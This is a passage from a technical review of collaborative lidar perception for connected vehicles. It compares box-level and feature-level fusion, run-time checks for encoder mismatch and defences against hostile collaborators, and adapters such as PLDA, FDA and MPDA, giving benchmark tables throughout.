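| VoxelNet, different training data | 72.9 | 57.6 |

In all four cases, the ego agent would have scored higher at AP@0.7 by ignoring its collaborator. With the PointPillars and VoxelNet collaborators trained on the same data, detection fusion even scored 7.5 and 6.1 points lower than feature fusion without an adapter.

Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to position error. The gap between the thresholds supports this explanation, because a slightly misplaced box can count as a hit at 0.5 but not at 0.7. On V2V4Real, detection fusion also raised AP@0.5 by 13.9 points over the baseline but AP@0.7 by only 2.4. Disagreement over scores is unlikely to be the main cause on DAIR-V2X, because detection fusion reached 48.5 against a baseline of 58.7 in a separate comparison of fusion methods where the agents apparently ran the same network.

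*CoSDH* (2025) reports a similar score of 50.5 for detection fusion on this dataset and offers another explanation. It argues that merging adds false, low-confidence boxes and lets collaborators' poorer boxes override the ego agent's better ones. The two explanations are compatible, since a position error can make a good box poor without lowering its confidence score.

Neither explains why collaborators trained on different data did less harm. A detector trained on V2V4Real may give lower scores in the unfamiliar scenes of DAIR-V2X. Its boxes would then rarely delete the ego agent's own but could still add objects the ego agent had missed. That would fit an AP@0.5 slightly above the baseline and an AP@0.7 just below it. Lu and colleagues don't report the scores needed to test this.

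Recalibration on a public dataset can't solve this problem, because the error arises when the ego agent moves the box into its own coordinates. A score that was accurate when the collaborator sent it is then too high. Several later methods therefore check or correct boxes on arrival. *CoSDH* discards collaborators' boxes with confidence below a threshold. *mmCooper* (2025) uses the agents' fused features to reject some boxes and shift others, but the ego agent must be able to interpret those features.

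Song and colleagues correct the collaborator's position instead. Their system, HyDRA, fuses features from compatible agents and only boxes from the rest. It matches the incoming boxes to objects it has already detected, then shifts and rotates the collaborator's estimated pose to align the pairs as closely as possible. Matches with higher confidence scores count for more, so an overconfident detector could still distort the correction. In a test with separately trained models, HyDRA's overall AP@0.7 was nearly 25% higher than detection fusion's. Part of this gain comes from fusing features with the compatible agents, so it doesn't measure the pose correction alone.

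### Other work on scores and disagreements

The need for a common scale is now widely accepted. *Multi-agent Collaborative Perception for Robotic Fleet* (2024), a review, considers it reasonable to assume identical models in a warehouse where all robots belong to one system, but not on public roads, where scores from different models need a common standard. *UNCAP* (2025) calibrates connected vehicles' scores with conformal prediction, which uses a detector's results on a separate calibration set to determine how much confidence to place in a new detection.

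*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2023) argues that NMS biases confidence estimates and proposes replacing it with a method that adjusts each box's score for the likelihood that the box is a duplicate. *VeriFuse* (2026) points out that fixed geometric rules can't determine why two agents disagree, a limit that better scores don't remove. Its agents normally exchange only boxes, but the system can request a limited amount of sensor evidence about a disputed region.

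### Sending boxes and rebuilding features

*Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* introduces ALF, which combines the two approaches. Collaborators send boxes, and the ego agent converts them into features compatible with its own network.

Each collaborator sends at most its 20 highest-confidence boxes. It describes each box with six numbers, two for the position of the centre and one each for width, length, heading and confidence. At 8 bits per number, a full message takes 120 bytes, while the compressed feature maps in V2V4Real are about 1,700 times larger. The ego agent draws the boxes on an empty top-down grid and fills the cells inside each box with that box's confidence score. A small network, the synthesiser, combines this grid with the ego agent's own feature map to produce a new feature map to represent the collaborator. The ego agent's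 fusion module processes this map as if an identical copy of its own encoder had produced it.

To train the synthesiser, the researchers move the collaborator's raw scan into the ego agent's coordinates and run it through the ego agent's encoder. This produces the map that a collaborator with the same encoder would have sent, and the synthesiser learns to approximate it from the boxes alone. The ego agent's encoder, fusion module and detection head stay frozen during training. The ego agent can then work with a new kind of collaborator without further adjustment, because it doesn't use that collaborator's features.

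The researchers tested ALF on V2X-Real, a set of real recordings from two cars and two roadside units. The score is AP averaged over cars, pedestrians and trucks. Across 64 tests with collaborators that differed from those used in training, ALF's AP@0.7 was 36% higher in relative terms than the best earlier method's. Its advantage was greatest where feature fusion had failed. The table covers the collaborators with 64-beam lidars discussed in the encoder experiments.

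| Fusion module and collaborator's encoder | Features, no special adaptation, AP@0.7 | ALF, AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CoBEVT, PP6 | 0.1 | 23.8 |
| CoBEVT, SD2 | 18.8 | 25.7 |
| AttnFuse, PP6 | 2.3 | 29.9 |
| AttnFuse, SD2 | 25.1 | 30.7 |

The benefit over working alone is much smaller. In a test where the collaborator had the same lidar and encoder settings as the ego agent, AP@0.7 rose from 29.5 with no boxes to 33.3 with 20 boxes. Sending more than 20 lowered the score, probably because the extra boxes were the least certain. Feeding the drawing to the fusion module without the synthesiser gave only 29.8.

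The paper compares ALF with four feature-based methods but not with NMS applied to the same boxes, so it doesn't show how much the rebuilt features add to ordinary detection fusion. The tests also left out position error and delay, which hurt detection fusion most in other experiments. ALF draws the collaborators' scores onto the grid without recalibrating them, so an overconfident detector could still cause errors. Recalibration would be a simple addition.

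### When boxes are the safer choice

Sharing boxes is safer than sharing features when the agents' networks were trained separately, nobody has tested a conversion between their features, and positions are accurate. On V2XSet, with accurate positions, detection fusion beat unadapted feature fusion by 25 points with the other PointPillars and by 18 with SECOND. A company can also measure its own detector's calibration on labelled data without access to anyone else's network, but it can't check whether its features suit another company's fusion module without that access.

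Detection fusion needs highly accurate positions. In the V2X-ViT experiments, small errors in position and timing made it perform worse than the no-fusion baseline. When collaborators' positions may be inaccurate, the ego agent could keep its own box whenever one of theirs overlaps it, and use their boxes only to add objects it hasn't detected. This wouldn't improve its own boxes, but it could still add hidden objects, such as the pedestrian behind the van.

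When all agents run the same network, sharing boxes instead of features lowers AP@0.7 by 3.4 points on OPV2V and 11 on V2XSet. Sharing only boxes discards some information, including weak evidence. If two collaborators each see a different part of the pedestrian and neither is confident enough to report a box, the ego agent receives nothing, whereas a fusion module with compatible features might have combined the two partial views into a detection.

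## Experiments on detecting the mismatch while the system runs

An ego agent could fuse features from compatible collaborators and take only bounding boxes from the rest. To do that on the road, it has to know which collaborators are compatible, but an ordinary system provides no signal of compatibility.

### Why nothing raises an alarm

Suppose the car on the far side of the parked van comes from another company. Both cars passed their makers' tests because each car's detection head works correctly with features from its own encoder. The fusion module computes with whatever values it receives, so any feature map of the right shape produces an output.

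The detector's output contains little that would reveal a missed object. A detection head scores every location and reports a box only where the score passes a threshold. A missed pedestrian therefore leaves no box or reported confidence, only a low score at that location, and empty road also produces low scores. On the road there are no ground-truth boxes to compare the output with, which is one reason Maleki and Radha (2026), in *PEARL*, rule out measuring detection accuracy at run time.

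The ego vehicle could fall back on its own sensors after a lost message, but it doesn't do so after a mismatch that raises no alarm. The fused result replaces the one the vehicle would have produced alone, even if that one would have been correct. The system computes the vehicle's own result only if it also runs the detection head on the unfused features.

The fault is also hard to trace after a crash. An investigator would need the feature maps that the ego vehicle received. In tests by Song and colleagues, an uncompressed map took up about 9 MB, so five collaborators sending ten maps a second would fill 1.6 TB an hour. A vehicle could keep just the last half-minute, about 13.5 GB. But without the sender's detection head, an investigator couldn't tell whether the sender had encoded a pedestrian in a form the ego vehicle couldn't read or had encoded no pedestrian at all.

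### Would an audit find it first?

Labelled test data can reveal the loss before any car goes on sale, as it did for Li and colleagues. Two companies could run the same kind of test without exchanging weights if one sent the other a set of scans and got feature maps back.

This works well for any pair of encoders that somebody has tested, but the number of pairs is a problem. If ten companies each have three software versions on the road, there are 30 encoders and 30 × 29 = 870 combinations of sender and receiver, and each additional version adds 60. Every test needs labelled scenes with several agents and the cooperation of a competitor. As the encoder swaps showed, testing within one fleet isn't enough, and a partial loss can be mistaken for a modest gain.

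The hazard argument therefore applies to untested pairs, and it weakens as audits cover more of them. A vehicle with a list of approved pairs could use boxes for any pair not on the list, but vehicles would have to tell each other which encoders they use.

### Checking the message and the output

Message validation checks a message's number of cells and channels, range of values, time of sending and digital signature against a specification. It catches corrupted messages, forged messages and feature maps of the wrong shape. A range check might also catch a channel whose values are ten times too large, but a message with two channels in the wrong order would pass.

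Song and colleagues tested how useful declared information is when agents are honest. On V2X-Real, the ego agent worked with one agent trained jointly with it and two trained separately, all with the same architecture and training data. Since the declarations matched, a system relying on them would fuse everyone's features. That gave an AP@0.7 of 23.8, slightly worse than the 24.5 from sharing only boxes. Five methods that first used a run-time check to identify the separately trained agents scored between 27.5 and 33.0. Some of that gain comes from what the methods did next, such as converting the features, but without the check nothing would have indicated that those steps were needed.

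A more exact declaration, such as a fingerprint of the encoder's weights, would work better. Each message could carry this fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The ego agent could then recognise identical copies and look up audited pairs, and the code would reveal nothing useful about the weights. The ego agent would reject a new release until somebody had tested it, even if the release was compatible. This follows from how fingerprints work and isn't an experimental result.

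The ego agent can also monitor the confidence of its fused boxes, which requires only its own output. A sudden drop might indicate a bad collaborator, but fog or distant traffic might also cause the drop. Mismatch can also raise confidence. In the theory section, the twin with one oversized channel raised it for an empty patch of road. The closest evidence here on mismatched but non-adversarial networks comes from image classifiers, which were often confidently wrong when given unconverted features.

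Monitors designed for a single vehicle can miss the mismatch for a different reason. One common approach compares the current sensor data, or the encoder's response to it, with the equivalent from training. In the scene with the van, the ego vehicle's own scan is ordinary, and the unfamiliar feature values enter after its encoder has finished. Such a monitor could help only if it checked the received feature maps or the fused map.

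### Testing the distribution of features

Balogh and Jelasity's detectors, which usually separated stitched features from the receiver's own, suggest that foreign features can be statistically recognisable. Dataset-shift detection uses the same idea. It tests whether a new batch of data could have come from the same distribution as a reference batch. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a standard measure for this:

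MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are feature lists drawn from the ego agent's distribution P, while y and y′ come from the collaborator's distribution Q. E means the average, and k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two lists are. If the distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. An engineer would compute MMD for many compatible agents and set the alarm threshold just above their usual values.

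For the three patches in the laboratory section, network A's features are (3, 1) for the car, (0, 2) for the bush and (0, 0) for empty road, and the swapped twin's are (1, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 0). With the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/10), the average similarity over all pairs, including each patch with itself, is 0.646 within each network and 0.624 between them, so MMD² is about 0.04.

If the collaborator is instead an identical copy of A looking at three patches of empty road, the average similarity is 1 within its features and 0.679 between its features and A's, so MMD² is about 0.29. This compatible collaborator scores more than six times higher than the incompatible one because it sees a different scene. The score also depends on the kernel. If k is the dot product of the two lists, MMD² becomes the squared distance between their averages. Both networks' features average (1, 1), so the swapped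 twin gets a perfect score of 0.

Li and colleagues use MMD only to train an adapter, whereas Maleki and Radha compare features at run time to choose a converter. Their ego agent stores several converters, each trained for one type of encoder. When an unknown collaborator joins, the ego agent passes the collaborator's features through every converter's comparison branch, which is trained to remove differences between encoders. It averages the results over the map and chooses the converter whose output has the highest cosine similarity to its own features.

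The test used honest agents, including one with a PointPillars encoder trained on OPV2V. The three best-matching converters trained on OPV2V had an average similarity of 0.875 and an AP@0.7 of 83.7. The three best-matching converters trained on V2XSet had 0.842 and 60.4, so their similarity was about 0.03 lower and their AP@0.7 about 23 points lower.

The same margin can mean very little in other cases. The table compares the converters for the joining encoder's type with the average over all stored converters. For the unseen type, it uses the converter with the highest similarity instead.

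| Joining agent's encoder | Test set | Advantage in similarity | Advantage in AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | OPV2V | 0.09 | 18.9 |
| PointPillars | OPV2V | 0.06 | 13.0 |
| PointPillars, unseen cell size | OPV2V | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| PointPillars, unseen cell size | V2XSet | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| VoxelNet | DAIR-V2X | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| PointPillars, unseen cell size | DAIR-V2X | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Higher similarity goes with higher accuracy in every row, so the measure is a reasonable way to rank converters. But an alarm needs an absolute threshold, which can't be set from these margins, and the best of several converters may still not be good enough. Maleki and Radha report no detection or false-alarm rates.

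Simpler comparisons ranked the converters less well. Selecting by cosine similarity without the layers that remove encoder differences lowered AP@0.7 from 83.7 to 76.8. Keeping those layers but using a distance based on summary statistics such as the mean lowered it to 75.3. The full selection took about 49 milliseconds per converter and ran once for each new collaborator.

### Useful disagreement

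Any comparison between the ego agent and a collaborator has the same problem MMD had on the empty road. If the ego vehicle sees six cars and the collaborator reports those six plus four hidden from the ego vehicle, an agreement test counts the four extra cars as discrepancies, even though learning about them is the reason to cooperate. A collaborator driving right behind the ego vehicle, with the same view, would pass the test easily but add almost no information.

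One remedy is to compare only the places that both agents can see. *DATA* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this while training a network to ignore differences between agents. It estimates how well each agent observes each cell and gives most weight to cells where the two estimates are similar. The paper doesn't use this method as a check while the system runs, and the method might fail in that role if the encoders are mismatched. The estimates come from the features, so an ego agent that can't interpret a collaborator's feature map can't reliably infer from it what the collaborator saw.

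The agents could send maps of free, occupied and unseen space instead. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence that looks for contradictions between such maps. If one car reports a vehicle in a space that another car's laser passed through, one of them must be wrong. This check can expose a hostile agent that invents objects. However, an honest agent with a mismatched encoder would probably pass, because its map is correct. The error appears only when the ego agent's network processes the features it sends.

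### Defences built against hostile collaborators

Other checks compare the ego agent's output before and after fusion. Researchers developed these consensus defences for attacks in which a hostile agent adds small, carefully chosen changes to its features. The attacker and victim normally run the same encoder, so the experiments measure how well the checks detect attacks and how often they flag honest, compatible agents, but don't test honest agents with different weights.

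Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, test each collaborator separately. The ego agent detects objects alone, then again with one collaborator's features added, and pairs the boxes from the two outputs. Each of its own boxes contributes a loss of

max(p − p′, 0) + φ(1 − IoU)

where p and p′ are the box's confidence before and after fusion, IoU is the overlap between the paired boxes, and φ sets the weight of a shift in position. A box that disappears counts as a large loss. New boxes cost nothing, which deals with useful disagreement because a collaborator can add hidden objects freely.

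This also limits the check to finding detections that a mismatch has spoiled. When network A detects a car and fusion with its twin lowers the output from 5 to 2, the lost box triggers the alarm. When the van hides the pedestrian, A detects nothing either alone or after fusion, so the loss is zero. The check therefore misses detections that cooperation should have added, as well as false objects in places where the ego agent had no box.

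A second test looks at how fusion changed the feature map. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the changes that honest collaborators cause. It should reconstruct unfamiliar changes poorly. For both tests, the ego agent compares the result with a stored set of honest examples and raises an alarm if very few of them were as extreme. The target was a false-alarm rate of 5%. On V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, Zhao and colleagues report these rates for the combined check:

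| Largest change to a feature value | Hostile agents detected | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.8% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 5.5% |

False alarms reduced accuracy much more on the real recordings of DAIR-V2X. With no attack, AP@0.5 was 65.0 without the defence and 60.6 with it. The ego vehicle scored 59.4 when a perfect defence removed the roadside unit, its only collaborator. The defence being tested therefore removed 4.4 of the 5.5 points that cooperation had added. Comparing boxes alone lowered the score by just 0.1 points, so the autoencoder was probably rejecting the honest roadside unit most of the time. The false-alarm rates in the paper cover only the simulated data.

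Feature mismatch might be easier to detect than these attacks because it changes the whole map and isn't designed to escape notice. One version of the defence needs no stored honest examples and looks for an ego agent whose output is unusually far from the others'. It assumes that an attack harms only its chosen victim. Mismatch breaks that assumption, since a mismatched sender would affect every receiver that runs the ego agent's network.

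*CP-uniGuard* (2025) reduces the number of comparisons by testing collaborators in groups. It splits them in half, accepts a half if its fused output agrees with the ego agent's own, and keeps splitting a half that fails. The alarm threshold adapts to recent scores, which the system sorts by its own earlier decisions. If a mildly mismatched collaborator passed at first, its scores would enter the record of normal behaviour and could make later detection harder.

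The paper states that both error rates stay below 5%, but its proof doesn't establish this. High scores mean good agreement, so the threshold must be no higher than the 5th percentile of honest scores to flag at most 5% of honest groups. The formula uses the 95th percentile, and the proof treats the two as the same. The paper also puts the chance of a wrong verdict below about 2% for a combined error rate of 1% and ten hostile agents among a hundred, but its own bound gives 0.01 × 10 × 7 = 0.7, or 70%.

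Hu and colleagues subtract the collaborator's aligned features from the ego agent's and train a classifier to recognise attacks from the difference, which avoids running the detection head for every comparison. They warn that a classifier given only the received features would raise many false alarms as the surroundings changed. But if the collaborator's encoder had been trained separately, the difference would be large even where both agents see the same car. The classifier might flag this at once, or it might respond unpredictably because it was trained on small perturbations.

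### Thirty false alarms a minute

Even a low false-alarm rate per message can produce too many alarms to be usable in a moving vehicle. Five collaborators that each send 10 messages a second produce 3,000 messages a minute. If a check wrongly flags 1% of them, the ego vehicle gets 30 false alarms a minute. At the 5.5 to 7.6% measured for MADE, it would get 165 to 228. If each alarm removed a collaborator for one frame, hidden cars could flicker in and out of the output.

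A check's usefulness also depends on the share of collaborators that are mismatched. If one in a hundred is mismatched, a check that detects 95% of mismatched agents and wrongly flags 5% of compatible ones would raise about one correct alarm and five false ones per 100 collaborators. But if most cars on the road run other companies' encoders, so that mismatch is normal, it makes more sense to use boxes by default and use a check to find the few collaborators whose features are safe to fuse.

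Two sets of weights stay compatible or incompatible until somebody changes one of them, so the ego agent can gather evidence of mismatch over several frames, decide once, and keep the result. A defence against attacks has to inspect every message, because an attacker can behave well for an hour and then strike. Averaging over frames won't remove every error, because a scan taken 100 milliseconds later shows nearly the same scene and may cause the same mistake.

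### Reading a collaborator's features back

HyDRA, Song and colleagues' system, uses this and also avoids the problem of useful disagreement. A new collaborator sends its feature map and detected boxes. The ego agent runs only this map, without adding its own features, through its fusion module and detection head, then compares the resulting boxes with the collaborator's. Both sets come from the same scan, so the comparison doesn't depend on what the ego agent can see.

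If the pedestrian is in the swapped twin's view, the twin's own head computes 5 from the features (1, 3) and reports a box. Network A's head computes −1 from the same features and reports nothing. An identical copy of A would send (3, 1), and both heads would compute 5. The check can therefore reveal the mismatch even though the pedestrian is hidden from A. Comparing fused output with ego-only output couldn't reveal it in this case.

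The ego agent pairs the two sets of boxes and gives each pair a quality score:

q = √( exp(−|c − c′|) × IoU )

The two confidence scores are c and c′. If they are 0.9 and 0.7 and the boxes overlap by 0.8, q is about 0.81. A box from the ego agent's reading scores zero if it has no partner. The system then computes average precision with these quality scores in place of hits and misses, treating the collaborator's boxes as the true ones. If the result is below a threshold, the ego agent ignores the collaborator's features and uses its boxes instead.

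On V2X-Real, the agent trained jointly with the ego agent averaged 0.51 and never scored below 0.236. The separately trained agent, which had the same architecture and training data, averaged 0.007. Two more training runs with other random seeds gave similar results, and the highest score from any of the three was 0.166. The two sets of scores were even further apart on OPV2V, and they stayed separate when the ego agent used SECOND. Position errors, typically 0.4 metres, hardly changed the scores.

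When Song and colleagues replaced the score with the average overlap of the paired boxes, they could no longer separate the two groups. That average leaves out unpaired boxes, which may provide most of the evidence.

The check is less reliable when few objects are in view. To measure this, the researchers kept only a random subset of the objects in each frame. In the table, a false alarm means rejecting the compatible agent, and a miss means accepting the separately trained one.

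| Objects compared per frame | False alarms, 1 frame | False alarms, 10 frames | Misses, 1 frame | Misses, 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 0.25% | 5.3% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 0.02% | 2.9% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.00% | 1.0% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.2% | 0.00% |

HyDRA decides after one frame if at least ten objects are available. Otherwise it waits for ten frames and uses boxes in the meantime. A false alarm does limited harm because the ego agent still receives the collaborator's boxes. In a separate test with position errors and different architectures, reversing every decision lowered AP@0.7 from 21.6 to 2.5.

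The ten-frame figures may be optimistic. The test selected objects at random, while in real traffic the same two or three cars stay in view from one frame to the next, so averaging would remove less of the error. The table also uses a threshold of 0.135, which is below the range that cleanly separates the agents in full scenes (0.166 to 0.236). With a threshold in that range, the system would reject compatible agents more often when few objects were visible.

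A larger gap is that the results don't cover partial mismatch. The compatible agent shared its training with the ego agent, and the incompatible ones scored close to zero. An encoder fine-tuned from an older release might score somewhere in between. Every agent also learned from the same dataset, so the results don't show how the check responds to different training data. The separately trained agent differed in both random seed and training method, because it learned to detect objects on its own.

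A good score shows that the ego agent can read the features but doesn't guarantee that fusing them will help. The check also depends on the collaborator's own detections. If the collaborator missed the pedestrian, its boxes can't show whether the ego agent would have misread the pedestrian's features. Because HyDRA stores its decision, it also wouldn't detect a change to the collaborator's encoder later in the same encounter.

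The computation takes 9.4 milliseconds per collaborator and frame on a powerful desktop graphics card, or 47 milliseconds for five collaborators tested one after another. Sending the data takes much longer. At the 27 megabits per second that OPV2V assumes, one uncompressed 9 MB map takes 2.7 seconds and ten take 27 seconds, longer than many encounters at a junction last. Compressing the maps would shorten this, but the learned compressor would also have to match between collaborators.

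### A test scene that both agents know

Two agents could also run their encoders on the same stored, labeled scan. The ego agent would read the collaborator's features and compare the result with the labels, which provide the correct answers that are unavailable on the road. Using the same scan also removes differences in viewpoint and errors in position. The scene could include dozens of objects, including many pedestrians and cyclists, so the check wouldn't depend on who is at the junction.

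A stored scene recorded from two viewpoints would let the ego agent test fusion directly. The agent would encode one view and fuse the result with the collaborator's features for the other. This test would also reveal any harm from features that are readable but combine badly with the agent's own.

Instead of the agents doing this over the radio, each company could publish its encoder's feature maps for the test scenes with every release, and every other company could run them through its own network. For the 30 encoders in the earlier example, companies could test all 870 combinations using 30 published sets of maps, without any two companies having to work together. A fingerprint in each message would then identify which result applies.

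These advantages follow from the design but have not yet been measured on real encoders. Companies might hesitate to publish the maps, since a competitor could use them to train an imitation of the encoder. They might also tune their encoders to the test scenes, so the scenes would have to change periodically. A scan from one type of lidar may not suit an encoder built for another. The test covers only the software, so it can't detect a collaborator whose lidar is dirty or has shifted on its mount.

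## Repair experiments and what they reveal about the mismatch

Two companies whose encoders don't match can train an adapter, a small network that converts the collaborator's features into a form the ego agent's network can use. If the adapter restores the accuracy lost to the mismatch, the collaborator's features must have held the necessary information in another form. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, but the adapter may also be too weak or badly trained.

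### What a conversion can restore

In the earlier example, network A represents a car as (3, 1), applies the weights (2, −1) and needs an output of at least 4. If a twin stores the two features in the opposite order, with A's first feature doubled and then increased by 1, it sends (1, 7) for the car, and A's weights turn that into −5. An adapter that swaps the two numbers, then subtracts 1 from the first and halves the result, recovers (3, 1), and A's output is 5.

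Suppose the twin's training recordings contained no electric scooters, and its encoder produces (0, 0) for both a scooter and empty road. An adapter that receives the same input in both cases has to return the same output. If it learns by minimising the squared difference from A's features, it will learn to return the average of A's features across those cells. If one in ten of the cells holds a scooter, which A would encode as (3, 1), and the rest hold road, which A would encode as (0, 0), the adapter returns (0.3, 0.1) every time. A's output is then 0.5, and the scooter goes undetected. The adapter's average error would still look small, because its output is nearly right for road.

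### PLDA, step by step

Lu and colleagues designed an adapter called PLDA for the DAIR-V2X experiment that separated training data from weights. Each company first trains its own detector on its own recordings, and the ego agent's company also trains a fusion module. Both companies then run their encoders on the same public dataset to produce pairs of feature maps. They have to exchange these maps, but not their weights or private recordings.

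The adapter processes a collaborator's map as follows:

1. A layer reshapes the map so that it has as many cells and channels as the ego agent's.
2. Further layers, which look at windows 7, 5 and 3 cells wide, refine the result into a map X.
3. Two other sets of layers compute a scale K and a shift B, with one number in each for every channel of every cell.
4. The adapter multiplies K and X element by element and adds B. The output is KX + B.

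Training minimises the mean squared difference between this output and the ego agent's features. For the twin that sends (1, 7), one solution is X = (7, 1), K = (0.5, 1) and B = (−0.5, 0), which gives (3, 1).

In that example, one fixed K and B would work for every scene. PLDA computes K, X and B from each incoming map, so it can apply one scale to a car and another to a wall. This makes it more flexible than the reordering, rescaling and mixing described in the theory section, so its success doesn't prove that the mismatch is limited to those operations.

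The ego agent's encoder, fusion module and detection head don't change, and the adapter's training uses no detection labels. The main criticism of stitching therefore doesn't apply, because PLDA, like direct matching, trains the adapter only to produce features that resemble the ego agent's own.

The table gives AP@0.7. For comparison, the ego agent scored 60.4 alone and 68.0 with a collaborator that had the same weights. MPDA is an older adapter, explained below.

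| Collaborator's encoder | No adapter | PLDA | MPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, same training data | 57.6 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| PointPillars, different training data | 58.0 | 67.9 | 67.7 |
| VoxelNet, same training data | 56.1 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| VoxelNet, different training data | 57.5 | 67.8 | 67.9 |

An adapter that only blocked the collaborator's features would raise the first score from 57.6 to about 60.4. The remaining 7.7 points must come from information in the collaborator's features, because PLDA leaves the ego agent's own features unchanged. The ego agent's network couldn't use that information before adaptation.

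The table also shows the effect of different training data. After conversion, it lowers the score by 0.2 points with PointPillars and 0.7 with VoxelNet. With MPDA, the drops are 0.2 and 0.1. All four differences are in the theoretically expected direction, but they are small compared with the 1.7-point gap between the paper's two no-fusion scores. An encoder trained on traffic in Ohio evidently still extracted nearly all the information needed to find vehicles at junctions in Beijing.

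That conclusion covers only vehicles. Lu and colleagues merged cars, vans, trucks and buses, which are all common in both datasets, into one class, so a gap like the missing scooters couldn't have shown up. They also don't name the public dataset. If it was DAIR-V2X itself, the adapter learned from scenes very similar to those in the test, and two companies with a less suitable public dataset might get worse results.

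Nobody also ran the control of adding PLDA to a pair of agents that already shared weights, to see whether its extra layers improve features that need no conversion. MPDA has this effect on V2XSet, where it raised a matched system's score from 71.2 to 73.4. A similar effect may explain why PLDA with VoxelNet scored half a point higher than the shared-weights system.

### FDA and the losses that remain

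Li and colleagues tried to repair the larger losses between OPV2V and V2XSet with a method called FDA. It has a correction network, C, which takes the collaborator's feature map F and outputs a map of the same size to add to it:

F′ = F + C(F)

Training minimises the detection loss plus a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty, which grows as the distribution of the corrected features moves away from the distribution of the ego agent's features. The penalty doesn't compare the maps cell by cell, so it can be low even when typical values are in the wrong places. The detection loss has to prevent that, and it needs labelled scenes.

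The ego agent's encoder and fusion network also continue training, while the collaborators' encoders stay frozen. FDA therefore does not test conversion alone, because the ego agent's network adapts to the foreign features while the correction network changes them. The table compares FDA with fine-tuning only the ego agent. All scores are AP@0.7.

| System | OPV2V, fine-tuned | OPV2V, FDA | OPV2V, shared weights | V2XSet, fine-tuned | V2XSet, FDA | V2XSet, shared weights |
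|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFuse | 43.4 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 46.8 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| V2VAM | 72.0 | 79.4 | 84.9 | 70.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 36.6 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 47.9 | 59.6 | 71.2 |
| CoBEVT | 56.0 | 74.7 | 85.2 | 54.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |

AttFuse had dropped 68 points to 13.0 on OPV2V, and FDA recovered 56 of those points. With FDA, all eight systems beat the no-fusion baseline, but seven remain more than 1.5 points below their shared-weights score.

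Most of the shortfall that remains after repair comes from less accurately placed boxes, as the repaired systems still find most of the vehicles they found before. On OPV2V, V2X-ViT with FDA is 0.5 points short at AP@0.5 but 4.0 points short at AP@0.7. For AttFuse, the shortfalls are 5.0 and 12.0 points.

The pattern of shortfalls doesn't fit well with the explanation that the collaborators' encoders failed to extract some information because they were running on scenes unlike their training data. V2X-ViT comes closest to a full recovery on OPV2V and is furthest from it on V2XSet, while V2VAM gets within 0.3 points on V2XSet even though its collaborators' encoders had never seen a roadside unit in training. A fixed loss of information should have affected the four systems more evenly, although each system has its own encoders, so some may have lost more than others. The study also can't show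 how much of AttFuse's missing 12 points comes from the data, because it has no pair trained separately on the same data.

An ablation of FDA suggests that much of the adaptation happened on the ego agent's side. With V2X-ViT on OPV2V, AP@0.5 was 74.7 after fine-tuning, 79.1 with the correction network, 83.2 with the MMD penalty and 89.7 with both. Without the correction network, nothing on the collaborator's side can change, so the penalty alone presumably works by pulling the ego agent's features towards the collaborators'. Adapting the ego agent could weaken its detection when no collaborator is nearby, which is why Lu and colleagues object to methods that retrain its fusion module and detection head.

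### MPDA and a failed repair with nothing missing

After their encoder swaps on V2XSet, Xu and colleagues tested MPDA, the first adapter for shared perception. A learned resizer matches the collaborator's map to the ego agent's grid and channels. Attention layers then compare the two maps and adjust the collaborator's. A classifier is trained to identify which encoder each map came from, while the adapter is trained to make the maps indistinguishable to the classifier. The fusion module is trained together with the adapter.

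With SECOND as the collaborators' encoder, AP@0.7 rose from 34.5 to 73.3. With the second PointPillars, it rose from 26.7 to 57.6, well above the no-fusion baseline of 40.2 but 13.6 points below the shared-weights score of 71.2. The resizer alone produced most of the gain in both cases, raising AP@0.7 to 72.1 and 54.8 respectively. The classifier added about one point.

The PointPillars result shows why an incomplete repair is poor evidence of missing information. When every agent used the PointPillars encoder, the system scored 70.1, so the encoder's features contained nearly all the information needed, at least for a network trained on them. MPDA did not convert all of that information, possibly because it was trained with a different PointPillars variant from the one in the test. All the encoders were trained on the same dataset, so private recordings can't explain the shortfall.

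MPDA is also slower than PLDA in Lu and colleagues' measurements, taking 34 milliseconds per map compared with 10. At that speed, MPDA would take 170 milliseconds to process maps from five collaborators one after another, which is longer than the interval between two scans. Xu and colleagues report more than 200 frames a second for MPDA, so its speed clearly depends on the hardware and the size of the maps.

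### What later methods ask of the participants

PLDA and MPDA need a separate adapter for each sender-receiver pair, which would mean 870 adapters for the 30 encoders in the audit example. Most later work tries to reduce this number. Nearly all of it varies the models or sensors but trains every agent on the same dataset, so it provides more evidence about different architectures than about private data.

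In *GT-Space*, Wang, Xu and Tan (2026) compared several methods on the same agents in OPV2V. The ego agent used lidar with the SECOND encoder. Its collaborator used either lidar with PointPillars or only cameras. The table gives AP@0.7.

| Method | Main requirement | Lidar collaborator | Camera collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collaboration | None | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Detection fusion | Boxes in a common format | 68.0 | 61.5 |
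| PnPDA | A converter between feature spaces | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| HEAL | A retrained encoder for each newcomer | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| STAMP | Two small converters per agent and a common feature space | 80.6 | 73.4 |
| GT-Space | One converter per agent, a common feature space and a common fusion network | 81.0 | 76.6 |

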